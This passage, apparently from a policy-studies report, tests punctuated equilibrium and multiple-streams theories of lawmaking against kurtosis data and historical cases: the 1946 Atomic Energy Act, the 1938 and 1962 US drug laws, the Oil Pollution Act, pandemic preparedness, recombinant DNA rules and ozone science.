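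Jones and colleagues compare a burst of lawmaking to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates together while pressure builds, and the accumulated pressure makes the eventual slip violent, even if nothing unusual happened just before. A burst of lawmaking therefore needs no dramatic event to set it off. The comparison assumes that unmet demands accumulate. If people give up, friction leads to inaction and no burst follows.

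### A statistical test

If governments responded to problems in proportion to their seriousness, then under fairly ordinary assumptions the yearly changes in policy would follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts more tiny changes than that, more huge ones and fewer in between. Researchers usually look for this pattern with a measure called kurtosis, which is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the average, divided by the square of the variance:

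kurtosis = [Σ(x − m)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − m)² / n]²

Here m is the average change and n is the number of changes. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Because of the fourth power, a change twice as far from the average counts sixteen times as much.

Two hypothetical policies with ten yearly changes each can have the same variance but different kurtosis. The first changes by −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The average is zero, the squares add up to 12 and the fourth powers add up to 36, so the variance is 1.2 and the kurtosis is 3.6 divided by 1.44, or 2.5. The second policy changes by +2.45 and −2.45 in two of the years and doesn't change in the other eight. Its variance is also 1.2, but its kurtosis is about 5 because all its change is concentrated in two years.

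Jones and colleagues calculated kurtosis for changes in US budgets, laws, hearings, news coverage and elections. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues later did much the same with 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They added L-kurtosis, a version that is less affected by a few extreme values and is about 0.123 for a normal distribution. Some of the American results follow.

| US series | Kurtosis, 2003 study | Kurtosis, 2009 study | L-kurtosis, 2009 study |
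|---|---|---|---|
| Elections to the House | 3.67 | 7.17 | 0.30 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.18 | 26.87 | 0.28 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 | 12.17 | 0.25 |
| House hearings | 29.28 | 26.89 | 0.33 |
| Laws enacted | 23.81 | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| Total federal spending | 59.55 | 56.04 | 0.54 |
| Budget authority by category | 85.29 | 66.47 | 0.48 |

Budget authority, the permission Congress gives agencies to commit money, hardly changes in most categories in most years, but occasionally it changes enormously. Danish and Belgian budgets follow the same pattern, with kurtosis between 58 and 198. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found this pattern in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary.

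The theory's statistical support is strongest for budgets and weaker for laws, so it may not explain both equally well. If friction explains the bursts, laws should have a higher figure than hearings, because passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. Both studies instead found a lower figure for laws than for House hearings. American laws also score lower than House elections on L-kurtosis, which Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues consider the most accurate single indicator. Averaged over all their American series, L-kurtosis is 0.26 both for elections and news and for the stages between those and the budget. In Belgium, it rises from roughly 0.24 for the first group to 0.30 for the second.

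Kurtosis is also a fragile measure. In *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kaplaner and Steinebach simulated 10,000 values and found that removing the three largest outliers changed the kurtosis dramatically. They prefer the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Applied to policy, it measures how concentrated the total change is in a few periods. For the two ten-year examples, it is 0.5 and 0.8. Workman and Thomas (2024) say the choice of measure is still debated.

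Whichever measure is used, bursts in policy are evidence of a disproportionate response only if the problems themselves did not come in bursts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* defends this assumption by arguing that governments face thousands of largely independent problems, so their combined changes should be roughly normal. But *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* shows that this also requires the spread of those changes to be the same from year to year. Suppose half of all years are quiet, with a variance of 1, and half are turbulent, with a variance of 9, and changes are normal within each kind of year. The pooled kurtosis is then 4.92, even if the government responds to every problem in exact proportion.

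### What bursts cannot reveal

Even a perfect measure of bursts would not show whether a problem or a solution set them off. One legislature might ignore a danger for eight years, recognise it in the ninth and then design a law from scratch. In another, campaigners might wait eight years with a finished bill and then find a scandal to attach it to. Both records would show eight years of no change followed by a large change, so their kurtosis would be the same. Kurtosis also does not depend on the order of the years, so it would be the same whether two large changes came ten years apart or one after the other.

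Friction may not be the only cause of bursts. Newspapers can switch topics easily, but their coverage comes in bursts too. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues take this as a sign that imitation and fashion may also matter. If politicians rush to copy one another, a burst may have little to do with accumulated pressure. Researchers have to follow particular policies over time to find out which explanation is right.

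### Nuclear power in the United States

Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is civilian nuclear power. The policy monopoly they studied began with a fight over a bill in 1945 and 1946, and that fight is a useful test of whether a ready-made draft is enough.

The Interim Committee, a wartime advisory body, drafted legislation that reached President Truman soon after the fighting ended, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* adds that the Army helped draft it. The draft became the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, testified that only government control could prevent misuse. Despite this backing, the bill failed. Many of the project's scientists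 objected to military control of research and wanted to exchange information freely again after the war. They became political activists, and Truman withdrew his support.

Senator Brien McMahon then persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, with himself as chair. This was a change of venue, because the military affairs committees had handled the first bill and were likely to see the atom as a weapon to be guarded. Disputes over which committee should handle a subject, such as the one over a Senate AI committee, are partly about what kind of subject it is. After daily hearings, McMahon introduced a substitute bill on 20 December 1945. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small.

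People treated the dispute as a choice between military and civilian control, although *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the May-Johnson bill had civilian provisions too. The final law, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, was a compromise. It put a five-member civilian commission in charge, with a military committee to advise it.

This case fits poorly with the simple form of the ready-solution view. Within weeks of the public learning about the bomb, there was a detailed proposal backed by the president and the Army. After months of public argument, Congress instead passed a bill that McMahon introduced. But Congress had not settled what the problem was, either. It declared in the first section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that the social, economic and political effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined." Both sides' agreement that the government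 had to control the technology was enough to pass a law.

The act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, which handled nuclear legislation for the next three decades. The committee and the commission, which from 1954 both promoted and regulated private reactors, formed the core of a policy monopoly. The image of nuclear power was initially excellent. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) observes that Americans in 1955 expected electricity "too cheap to meter," but two decades later were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous.

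The image and the venues changed together. An official history from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has chapters on separate disputes, raised by different people, over emergency cooling, radiation limits and the heated water that power stations discharged. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the commission had not taken environmental effects seriously enough. The ruling applied the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress had passed for federal decisions in general, so opponents won using a law that already existed. Wider environmental reviews then gave outsiders more to examine and more opportunities to object. In 1974 Congress voted to split the commission, separating regulation from promotion, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee.

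All of this happened before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so the accident cannot have caused the monopoly to collapse. The opponents also did not need to agree on how to define the problem. Someone worried about warm rivers and someone worried about a meltdown could both distrust the people in charge. A shared negative image was enough to break the monopoly, but it did not settle what should replace it.

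### Searching for problems and searching for solutions

Policy monopolies are good at refining their existing policies but bad at noticing what is wrong with them. In *The Politics of Information*, Baumgartner and Jones (2015) extend this point to how governments look for information, and they distinguish expert search from entropic search. Expert search suits problems that people already understand. A few specialists compare options, and a clear chain of command carries out the best one. For poorly understood problems, entropic search works better. It brings in people with different backgrounds and has several organisations examine the same subject, because any one of them may miss something. Walker's (2015) review of the book links expert search to finding solutions and entropic search to defining problems.

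"Entropic" refers to a statistical measure of how spread out something is. Baumgartner and Jones applied one to congressional committees, using the share of each committee's hearings that went to each subject. With the usual formula, −Σp ln p, where p is a subject's share, a committee that held all its hearings on one subject would score zero, and one that divided them equally among four would score about 1.39. A higher score means committees spread their hearings more widely across subjects, so more of them are likely to look at a given subject from different angles.

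In their summary of the manuscript, Baumgartner and Jones (2012) report that this diversity rose from the Second World War until the late 1970s and then declined slightly. The number of separate topics Congress dealt with followed a similar curve and peaked in 1978. The Reagan administration began cutting or closing executive-branch offices that analysed policy.

Baumgartner and Jones give two reasons why governments cut back on looking for problems. The first is that the search tends to succeed, and when officials discover a new problem, somebody will propose a programme to deal with it. People who want a smaller government therefore have a reason not to look, which Baumgartner and Jones call the paradox of search. The second is that a diverse search is unpleasant to manage, because it produces overlapping responsibilities and contradictory reports. Leaders get frustrated with the confusion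 and go back to tight control and familiar solutions, even when a problem is too complicated for those methods.

Gupta (2016) points out that each kind of search has a drawback. An unchecked search for problems makes government grow, while experts working alone may leave out important facts and recommend the wrong policy. The historical evidence suggests, but does not establish, that wider search caused more lawmaking. Baumgartner and Jones measured both the diversity of the search and the number of topics partly from the same hearings, so the two were likely to rise and fall together. They found similar curves in laws and Supreme Court decisions, which strengthens the case, but popular demand for more government could have produced both more hearings and more laws.

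If they are right, the textbook order of lawmaking has a practical weakness, because governments are often least willing to fund the first step. An expert committee can compare ten designs for a safety test without asking whether testing is the right response.

### How the two theories differ

Punctuated equilibrium and multiple streams have much in common. Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, notes that Baumgartner and Jones built on Kingdon's work on policy entrepreneurs. But the two theories lead to different expectations in several places.

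The first concerns finished proposals, which Kingdon expected to exist before the window opens. Baumgartner and Jones do not need this assumption, because in their account a surge of attention brings in new people who may rewrite the rules themselves. McMahon's bill fits their account better, but the substitute came less than three months after the first call for a vote, and a more complicated subject might not allow that speed.

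Baumgartner and Jones also have a reason to expect long neglect to end in a big law, while Kingdon's multiple streams framework has no particular implication for a law's size. And they expect campaigners who fail in one institution to try others, so a subject stuck in Congress may advance in the states or the courts. In most applications of Kingdon's framework, researchers follow a proposal through one national government.

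Another difference concerns elections. Kingdon treats a new government as one of the main sources of policy windows, but *The Politics of Information* reports little systematic connection between party control and the growth of the US policy agenda, though elections that politicians read as a mandate had some effect. In Britain, Peter John and Will Jennings looked at the 27 largest shifts in priorities in the Queen's Speech, the government's yearly statement of its plans. Only six came in the first year of a new government. This counts against a simple version of Kingdon's claim, but not conclusively, because if new governments were rare, six could still be more than their share.

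For many laws, the evidence fits punctuated equilibrium theory and Kingdon's theory equally well. Baumgartner and colleagues themselves describe the 1968 crime law as a case of Kingdon's window opening. Researchers could cite the same news stories and hearings as evidence of a changed policy image or of a broker who successfully framed a problem. Baumgartner and colleagues also concede that they cannot predict when a burst will come or how it will turn out, and Kingdon's followers have the same difficulty with windows.

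New technologies pose a further problem for Baumgartner and Jones's theory, because much of it explains how outsiders break up an established policy monopoly. A new subject may have no agency, committee or settled image to attack. The theory's account of scarce attention still applies, and so does friction, since a bill on a new danger has to get through the same chambers as any other. But in 1946 there was no monopoly over atomic energy policy to break up, and Congress created one while still unsure what civilian atomic energy would do.

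## Do disasters create new laws or pass old drafts?

People often explain a safety law by the disaster that came before it. The article *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* describes crisis followed by legislation as a familiar pattern in US environmental policy. It gives the example of chemical contamination at Love Canal in New York State, which led to the Superfund law on toxic waste. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls the idea that disasters lead to regulation commonplace among scholars of regulation.

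But a law's passage after a disaster does not show who wrote its text or when. In three of the best-known American cases, members of Congress had introduced a bill before the disaster but failed to pass it. The disasters revived those bills, and Congress changed all three substantially before passing them.

### Why some disasters get more attention than others

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why only some of these focusing events change the agenda. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book list five influences on how much attention a disaster gets: news coverage, deaths and damage, the disaster's scope, how many groups speak up about the issue, and attitudes to existing policy.

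This model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, according to the slides, because earthquakes have more politics around them. Testimony to Congress helps illustrate this. When witnesses at earthquake hearings were not discussing a particular earthquake, they mainly talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal effort to limit damage from future earthquakes. Witnesses at hurricane hearings mainly talked about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane.

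The earthquake programme gave scientists and engineers a policy to defend and improve between disasters. An organised group like this can use the attention after a disaster to promote a proposal. Even so, witnesses who discussed a specific earthquake also talked mainly about relief. Victims need money and shelter immediately, so people who want to prevent the next disaster must compete with them for legislators' time. The comparison between earthquakes and hurricanes suggests that organised experts matter but does not prove it, because the two also differ in other ways, such as how much warning people get.

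### Do worse disasters lead to more policy change?

In 2005, governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN-coordinated plan for reducing the risk from natural hazards. Countries rated their own progress on 22 activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used these ratings to test whether disasters lead to reform.

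For each of 85 countries, they subtracted the average rating for 2007–2011 from the average for 2011–2015. They compared this change with the number of floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazard events in 2007–2011, and with the deaths, economic losses and people affected. Because a flood that is ordinary in one country may be extraordinary in another, they divided each figure by the country's long-term average. They repeated the analysis with averages covering 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

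About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not report more progress than the rest. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. Japan's economic losses, including those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, were 3.4 times its 30-year average, yet its rating did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and its rating rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the sample. The largest increase, 1.55, was in Swaziland, where hazards had affected fewer people than usual.

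The countries' own disaster agencies supplied most of the ratings, and nobody outside verified them. The ratings also cover a broad plan, so one major law might barely change the average. The timing could also hide some reforms. If an earthquake struck in 2008 and the government responded in 2009, the response would raise the country's starting score and make its later improvement look smaller.

Despite these weaknesses, the study is a good reason not to expect reform in proportion to the damage. The seriousness of the AI incidents of 2026 is therefore not enough reason to expect a law. The results do not count against Kingdon's theory, though, because Nohrstedt and colleagues had no data on whether anyone had a workable proposal ready.

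### The elixir deaths and the 1938 drug act

In 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the US food and drug law of 1906. According to *Part II*, a chapter of the US Food and Drug Administration's official history, reformers' demands included quality standards for food, a ban on false claims about what drugs could cure, and regulation of cosmetics and medical devices. The agency exhibited harmful and useless products that were legal at the time, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it. A reporter called the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors".

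Congressional committees held hearings on the bill in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but it did not pass. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the two sides had settled most of their arguments by 1937, but Congress had still not acted.

That summer the S. E. Massengill Company in Tennessee developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug already used safely as tablets and powder. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of its Elixir Sulfanilamide but did not test its toxicity, which the law did not require. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* counts 105 deaths, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* breaks these down into 71 adults and 34 children. USP, which sets standards for medicines, counts 107.

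Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. The word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and because it had none, the agency could treat the label as false. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal authority to recover it.

The deaths changed the text of the bill as well as speeding it up. Congress added a section requiring manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not act on an application within 60 days, the drug could go on sale. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann describes proof of safety as the 1938 act's core change to drug law. Reformers had already wanted the act's food standards, factory inspections and rules for cosmetics and medical devices before the elixir deaths.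 They had also wanted the act to control advertising, but a separate law gave drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission.

Earlier deaths had not had this effect. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA in 1937, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had already caused many deaths and cases of blindness. The elixir killed its victims within about two months, all because one company had failed to run a simple test. In Stone's terms this was an inadvertent cause, namely negligence, and the obvious remedy was a duty to test.

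A political change just before passage is harder to find. Roosevelt's election in 1932 had given the reformers a sympathetic president, but that was five years before the deaths, and no national election took place between the deaths and the signing of the act on 25 June 1938. Cavers writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Supporters of the bill were fighting to stop Congress from passing a weak one. If Cavers is right, the deaths made the act stronger, and perhaps earlier, but they were not the reason the United States got a new drug law.

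### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust and monopoly subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He wanted to lower drug prices, partly by changing patent law. During the hearings, a former company executive criticised the industry's advertising and said that some of its products did not work. The claim surprised many people and led the inquiry to also consider whether drugs were effective.

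Kefauver's 1961 bill dealt with prices, but it also gave the FDA more control over drug trials. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it. According to FDA historian John Swann, some members of Kefauver's own party also opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first.

Thalidomide was a sedative that also seemed to relieve morning sickness. A German company began selling it in 1956. Another company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

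By then, the American applicant had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for a trial, and 15,000 to 20,000 patients took it. Swann counts about 17 affected births in the United States, roughly ten of them connected with the trial, and 8,000 to 10,000 worldwide. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide figure above 10,000.

At first this did not help Kefauver's bill. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, warned the FDA and then Congress in 1962, but the press published only a couple of reports. In July, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. The story quickly became national and international news, and President Kennedy signed the law in October.

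This is close to what the ready-solution hypothesis predicts. Kefauver drew attention to a problem in order to pass his struggling bill, and because the bill had begun as a remedy for high prices, this was also a case of solution-led coupling. But Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition before passing the bill, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

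The stricter control of trials survived. Companies also had to prove that a new drug worked, and researchers had to get patients' informed consent. The FDA took over regulating prescription drug advertising and gained wider inspection powers.

Critics have asked what some of the 1962 rules had to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an article arguing that the problem was safety, which the 1938 act already covered. In the full article, Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards also conclude that even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market.

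The criticism is fair for the effectiveness requirement but weaker for the rules on trials, because the 1938 act had not stopped a company from distributing an unapproved drug to thousands of people in a trial with little supervision. More than half of the American cases came from that trial.

The people who got the 1962 law passed started with different definitions of the problem. Kefauver began with prices, the newspapers wrote about birth defects, and the largest change in the law concerned effectiveness. This counts against the definition-first hypothesis but does not refute it, because most of the price provisions were gone by the final vote, and legislators could agree that companies were selling and testing drugs without enough evidence.

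### Two oil spills and one bill

Congress spent 14 years failing to pass a comprehensive law on who should pay for oil spills. Walter Jones, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of such a bill, described these failures in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (1989) while the bill was still before Congress.

The first version came from the administration in July 1975, after Congress asked for a way to replace conflicting state and federal laws. A House committee revised it in 1976. Under the bill, shipowners would pay for damage up to a limit, and a $200 million fund, financed by a fee of up to three cents per barrel of oil, would cover the rest. The bill also included preemption, meaning federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Walter Jones calls preemption a cornerstone of that bill. It was the main reason later versions failed.

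Just before Christmas 1976, the tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, and over the next month it leaked about 8.5 million gallons of oil. A detailed bill was available, and the House passed it in September 1977 by 322 votes to 59. But the Senate did not pass its own version until October 1978, ten days before the session ended, and the two chambers ran out of time to resolve their disagreements about preemption and whether to cover other hazardous substances. Congress raised some existing liability limits and set up a fund for spills from offshore production, but it did not enact the comprehensive law.

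Much larger spills off France in 1978 and in Mexican waters in 1979 did not get the bill passed. In 1980 supporters attached the oil provisions to the Superfund bill on toxic waste, but lost them in negotiations between the two chambers. The Reagan administration opposed the bill when it took office and changed its position in 1984. In 1986 Congress approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to finance the fund, which would take effect once it passed the rest of the law, but it missed its own deadline and had to extend it.

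On 16 March 1989, Walter Jones reintroduced the bill. Eight days later, the *Exxon Valdez* spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. *30 Years Ago*, a timeline from NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, gives both dates and lists later spills, including three that happened at almost the same time in June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston area. In *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, Moorman and Stone attribute the act's eventual unanimous passage to public concern about these three spills and the one in Alaska.

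Even then, passage took 17 months. The journalist Anne Mulkern recalled in 2010 that Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups all agreed on the need for legislation. They disagreed about what should be in it. In June 1989, Walter Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 for his version of preemption. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* reported that the full House instead voted in November to let states keep and enact stricter laws.

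The Senate had passed its own bill in August 1989, but Crow's *Watching Washington* (1990) reported the following June that little had happened since negotiators began trying to reconcile it with the House bill. According to the Texas Observer (1990), the bill was held up by preemption and a requirement for tankers to have double hulls. Another tanker, the *Mega Borg*, had just caught fire and spilled oil off Texas. Both chambers passed the final version unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls and gave Walter Jones the federal fund he had wanted, but it did not include the preemption he had also sought, so states could still impose stricter liability.

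The *Argo Merchant* and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled similar amounts of oil, and a bill was ready both times, so neither fact explains why only the second spill produced the law. The *Argo Merchant* grounded in international waters, while the *Exxon Valdez* fouled fairly pristine Alaskan waters, and more spills afterward kept the subject in the news. The House also gave way on preemption, which the Senate had long resisted. That concession mattered most for the vote, because it changed the position of people who had been blocking the bill. Nobody can tell whether the House would have made it without the *Exxon Valdez*.

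### What the old bills contributed

The gap between disaster and law varied a great deal.

| Law | First bill | Disaster | Signed | Time from disaster to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 1933 | Elixir deaths, September–October 1937 | June 1938 | About 8 months |
| 1962 drug amendments | 1961 | Thalidomide, front-page US news in July 1962 | October 1962 | About 3 months |
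| Oil Pollution Act | 1975 | *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | August 1990 | About 17 months |

A close match between a draft and a disaster does not guarantee a quick law. The oldest bill took the longest to pass, although its sponsors had written it for exactly the kind of disaster that occurred. The thalidomide story produced a law in three months, even though Kefauver had designed his bill mainly to deal with prices. A close match may have more effect on how much of the draft survives, since Kefauver lost most of his price provisions while Walter Jones kept the basic structure of his compensation scheme.

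The disasters also made it easy to agree on the harm and its cause, since nobody could seriously dispute that the elixir was poisonous or that the oil had come from the tanker. So none of the three cases refutes the claim that legislators must agree on both before they act. The oil bill does show that such agreement is not enough. Large majorities in the House had supported it since 1977, but it failed repeatedly because legislators could not agree on how much power to leave to the states.

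### Does hindsight pick out the winning drafts?

A sceptic could say that the old drafts look important only in hindsight. Members of Congress introduce so many bills that anyone looking back from a successful law will probably find an earlier bill that resembles it.

One way to test this objection is to choose a bill and follow it forwards. Walter Jones's article allows this because he published it in 1989, before he knew whether the bill would pass. His committee had approved some version of it in every Congress since the one that began in 1975. Seven Congresses in a row ended without a comprehensive law, and the eighth passed one. Someone who studied only the eighth would greatly overestimate how likely a finished draft is to become law, even after a large spill. As a sponsor, Jones had reason to make his opponents look obstructive, but his account of the failed bills relies on votes and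 dates that anyone can check.

Hindsight can also make an old draft look more like the final law than it was. NOAA's timeline begins with the bill that Walter Jones introduced in March 1989, and the 1962 law still carries Kefauver's name. A researcher who matched laws to drafts by bill number or sponsor would count both as old drafts that passed, and would miss that Jones's bill lost preemption and Kefauver's lost most of its price provisions. Comparing the texts provision by provision takes longer but avoids this mistake.

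The three successes also can't show what Congress would have done without a ready-made bill. The oil spill law of 1970 might be a case where Congress acted without one. It followed a tanker wreck off Britain in 1967 and a blowout off California in 1969, and it made spillers liable for cleanup costs for the first time. Walter Jones mentions no earlier bill behind it, but he was writing about a different bill and may not have looked for one.

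## When have legislatures acted on a new risk before it caused a disaster?

The drug and oil spill laws followed visible deaths or damage. When a new danger has done little harm, lawmakers have to rely on other evidence. DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* examines how the US government deals with such problems, using nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and global warming as cases.

### Case counts as warnings

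DeLeo thinks indicators are the most promising of Kingdon's three routes to official attention for anyone who wants to prepare in advance. He explained in an interview with Murphy, in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, that focusing events and feedback come too late, but experts can use counts of cases and deaths to forecast where a disease is heading. Someone still has to interpret the counts, because a few dozen human infections with bird flu may look like a minor farming problem until an expert persuades officials that a pandemic could follow.

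DeLeo (2017), in *Information Matters…Sometimes*, compared US policy on avian influenza, swine influenza and Ebola. Avian influenza caused only small outbreaks in Southeast Asia from 2004 to 2007 and never became a pandemic, yet Congress passed several preparedness laws during this period. One put the health department in charge of the federal response to health emergencies, and another protected vaccine makers from lawsuits over products developed against a pandemic. When cases rose quickly, as with swine influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, the disease went straight onto the agenda, but Congress passed few new laws because nobody had time to work out a proposal and build a coalition.

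A slow rise in cases does not guarantee action: Congress largely ignored the Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s. DeLeo claims only that policy change is more likely after a slow rise that gets policymakers' attention than after a fast one. Part of this pattern may have simpler explanations. Congress had already passed its influenza laws by the time swine influenza arrived in 2009, so it had less left to do. In 2005, Hurricane Katrina had also embarrassed the government over disaster preparedness, independently of bird flu.

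DeLeo warns that health may be unusual because people rarely dispute counts of disease cases and deaths. Global warming also has plenty of indicators, but conservative and industry groups challenge even average temperatures to weaken the case for action. A rising indicator is therefore not enough to prompt legislation if the groups that a law would burden can cast doubt on the indicator.

### Recombinant DNA: agreed rules but no federal law

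In 1972 and 1973, scientists in the United States first joined DNA from different sources to make recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) describes how biologists, lawyers, physicians, officials and journalists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to draw up research guidelines. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then wrote detailed rules, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The rules required stronger containment for riskier experiments and prohibited some altogether.

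No accident had prompted these rules. In *Testimony/California State Legislature*, Singer (1977) told legislators that the rules were going ahead although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce hazardous organisms.

According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon agreed to impose them on the scientists they funded, and most companies chose to follow them, but no one could force a private laboratory to comply. To close this gap, Congress only had to extend the guidelines, which scientists had already spent more than a year working out.

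Attention rose after the guidelines came out, and Spivak and colleagues think this was because the guidelines showed legislators that the technology was no longer theoretical. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, local politician Alfred Vellucci tried to stop the research at Harvard, warning that something like Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. According to Time's *Doomsday*, an eight-member citizens' board studied the question, and the city council then allowed the work under standards slightly stricter than NIH's. Maryland and New York passed state laws, and Berkeley, Princeton and several other towns adopted their own rules, all before any disaster had occurred.

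Congress did not legislate. In 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a commission to study scientific breakthroughs. The Senate passed his bill in May 1976, but it died in the House. Spivak and colleagues count 14 further bills between the publication of the guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. Some would have created study commissions, and others would have licensed laboratories and punished violations with fines or prison.

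A memo by a House subcommittee's adviser makes these failures harder to explain. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman wrote in early 1978 that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and a clear majority of scientists had always agreed that the guidelines were sound and should apply to everybody. The 1977 bills had stalled because they contained so much administrative detail, which members kept proposing to amend. Zimmerman proposed a two-year stopgap that would apply NIH's safety standards to all laboratories, allow inspections and set a civil fine of $5,000. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, personally endorsed it.

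Zimmerman expected preemption to be the hardest issue, and it did prove divisive. Universities wanted a federal law that would stop cities from adding restrictions, while environmental groups wanted to keep local powers. In June 1978, The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that a House committee had approved a bill with a strong federal override and that Kennedy, who sponsored the Senate bill, supported the right of local governments to go further. Much the same question stalled the oil spill bill for years.

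By then the danger also looked smaller. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the legislation was advancing just as some of the scientists who had raised the alarm became convinced that the work could be safe. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* describes a letter to Congress in which 137 delegates at a scientific conference in June 1977 opposed Kennedy's bill. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted experts on infection, who had a better idea of how unlikely the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic. Legislators gradually lost their enthusiasm during 1977 and 1978.

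These accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Zimmerman was promoting a bill, so he had reason to exaggerate how much everybody agreed. Fredrickson ran the agency whose guidelines would remain in force if Congress did nothing, and he hoped nobody would revive the bills. Spivak and colleagues, writing 40 years later, suggest that the ethical concerns never persuaded enough members. They also point to the technology's visible promise, since scientists had used it to produce human insulin by 1978. Their explanation is compatible with Zimmerman's, because legislators may have accepted the safety standards without caring enough to settle the dispute over local powers.

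The ready-made remedy probably also made a law less urgent. Federal researchers had to follow the guidelines and most companies chose to, so the bill would have changed fairly little in practice. In December 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, released revised guidelines that exempted many experiments. He also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private laboratories. Officials had earlier considered doing this through a law on communicable diseases, but decided that it would set an undesirable precedent.

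### Ozone: the same chemicals with and without substitutes

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere unchanged. Molina and Rowland proposed that ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle:

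Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so losing some of the layer would cause more skin cancer.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer was broadly right. It estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a possible range of 2% to 20%. It advised the government to wait up to two years for better data before regulating. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss due to CFCs.

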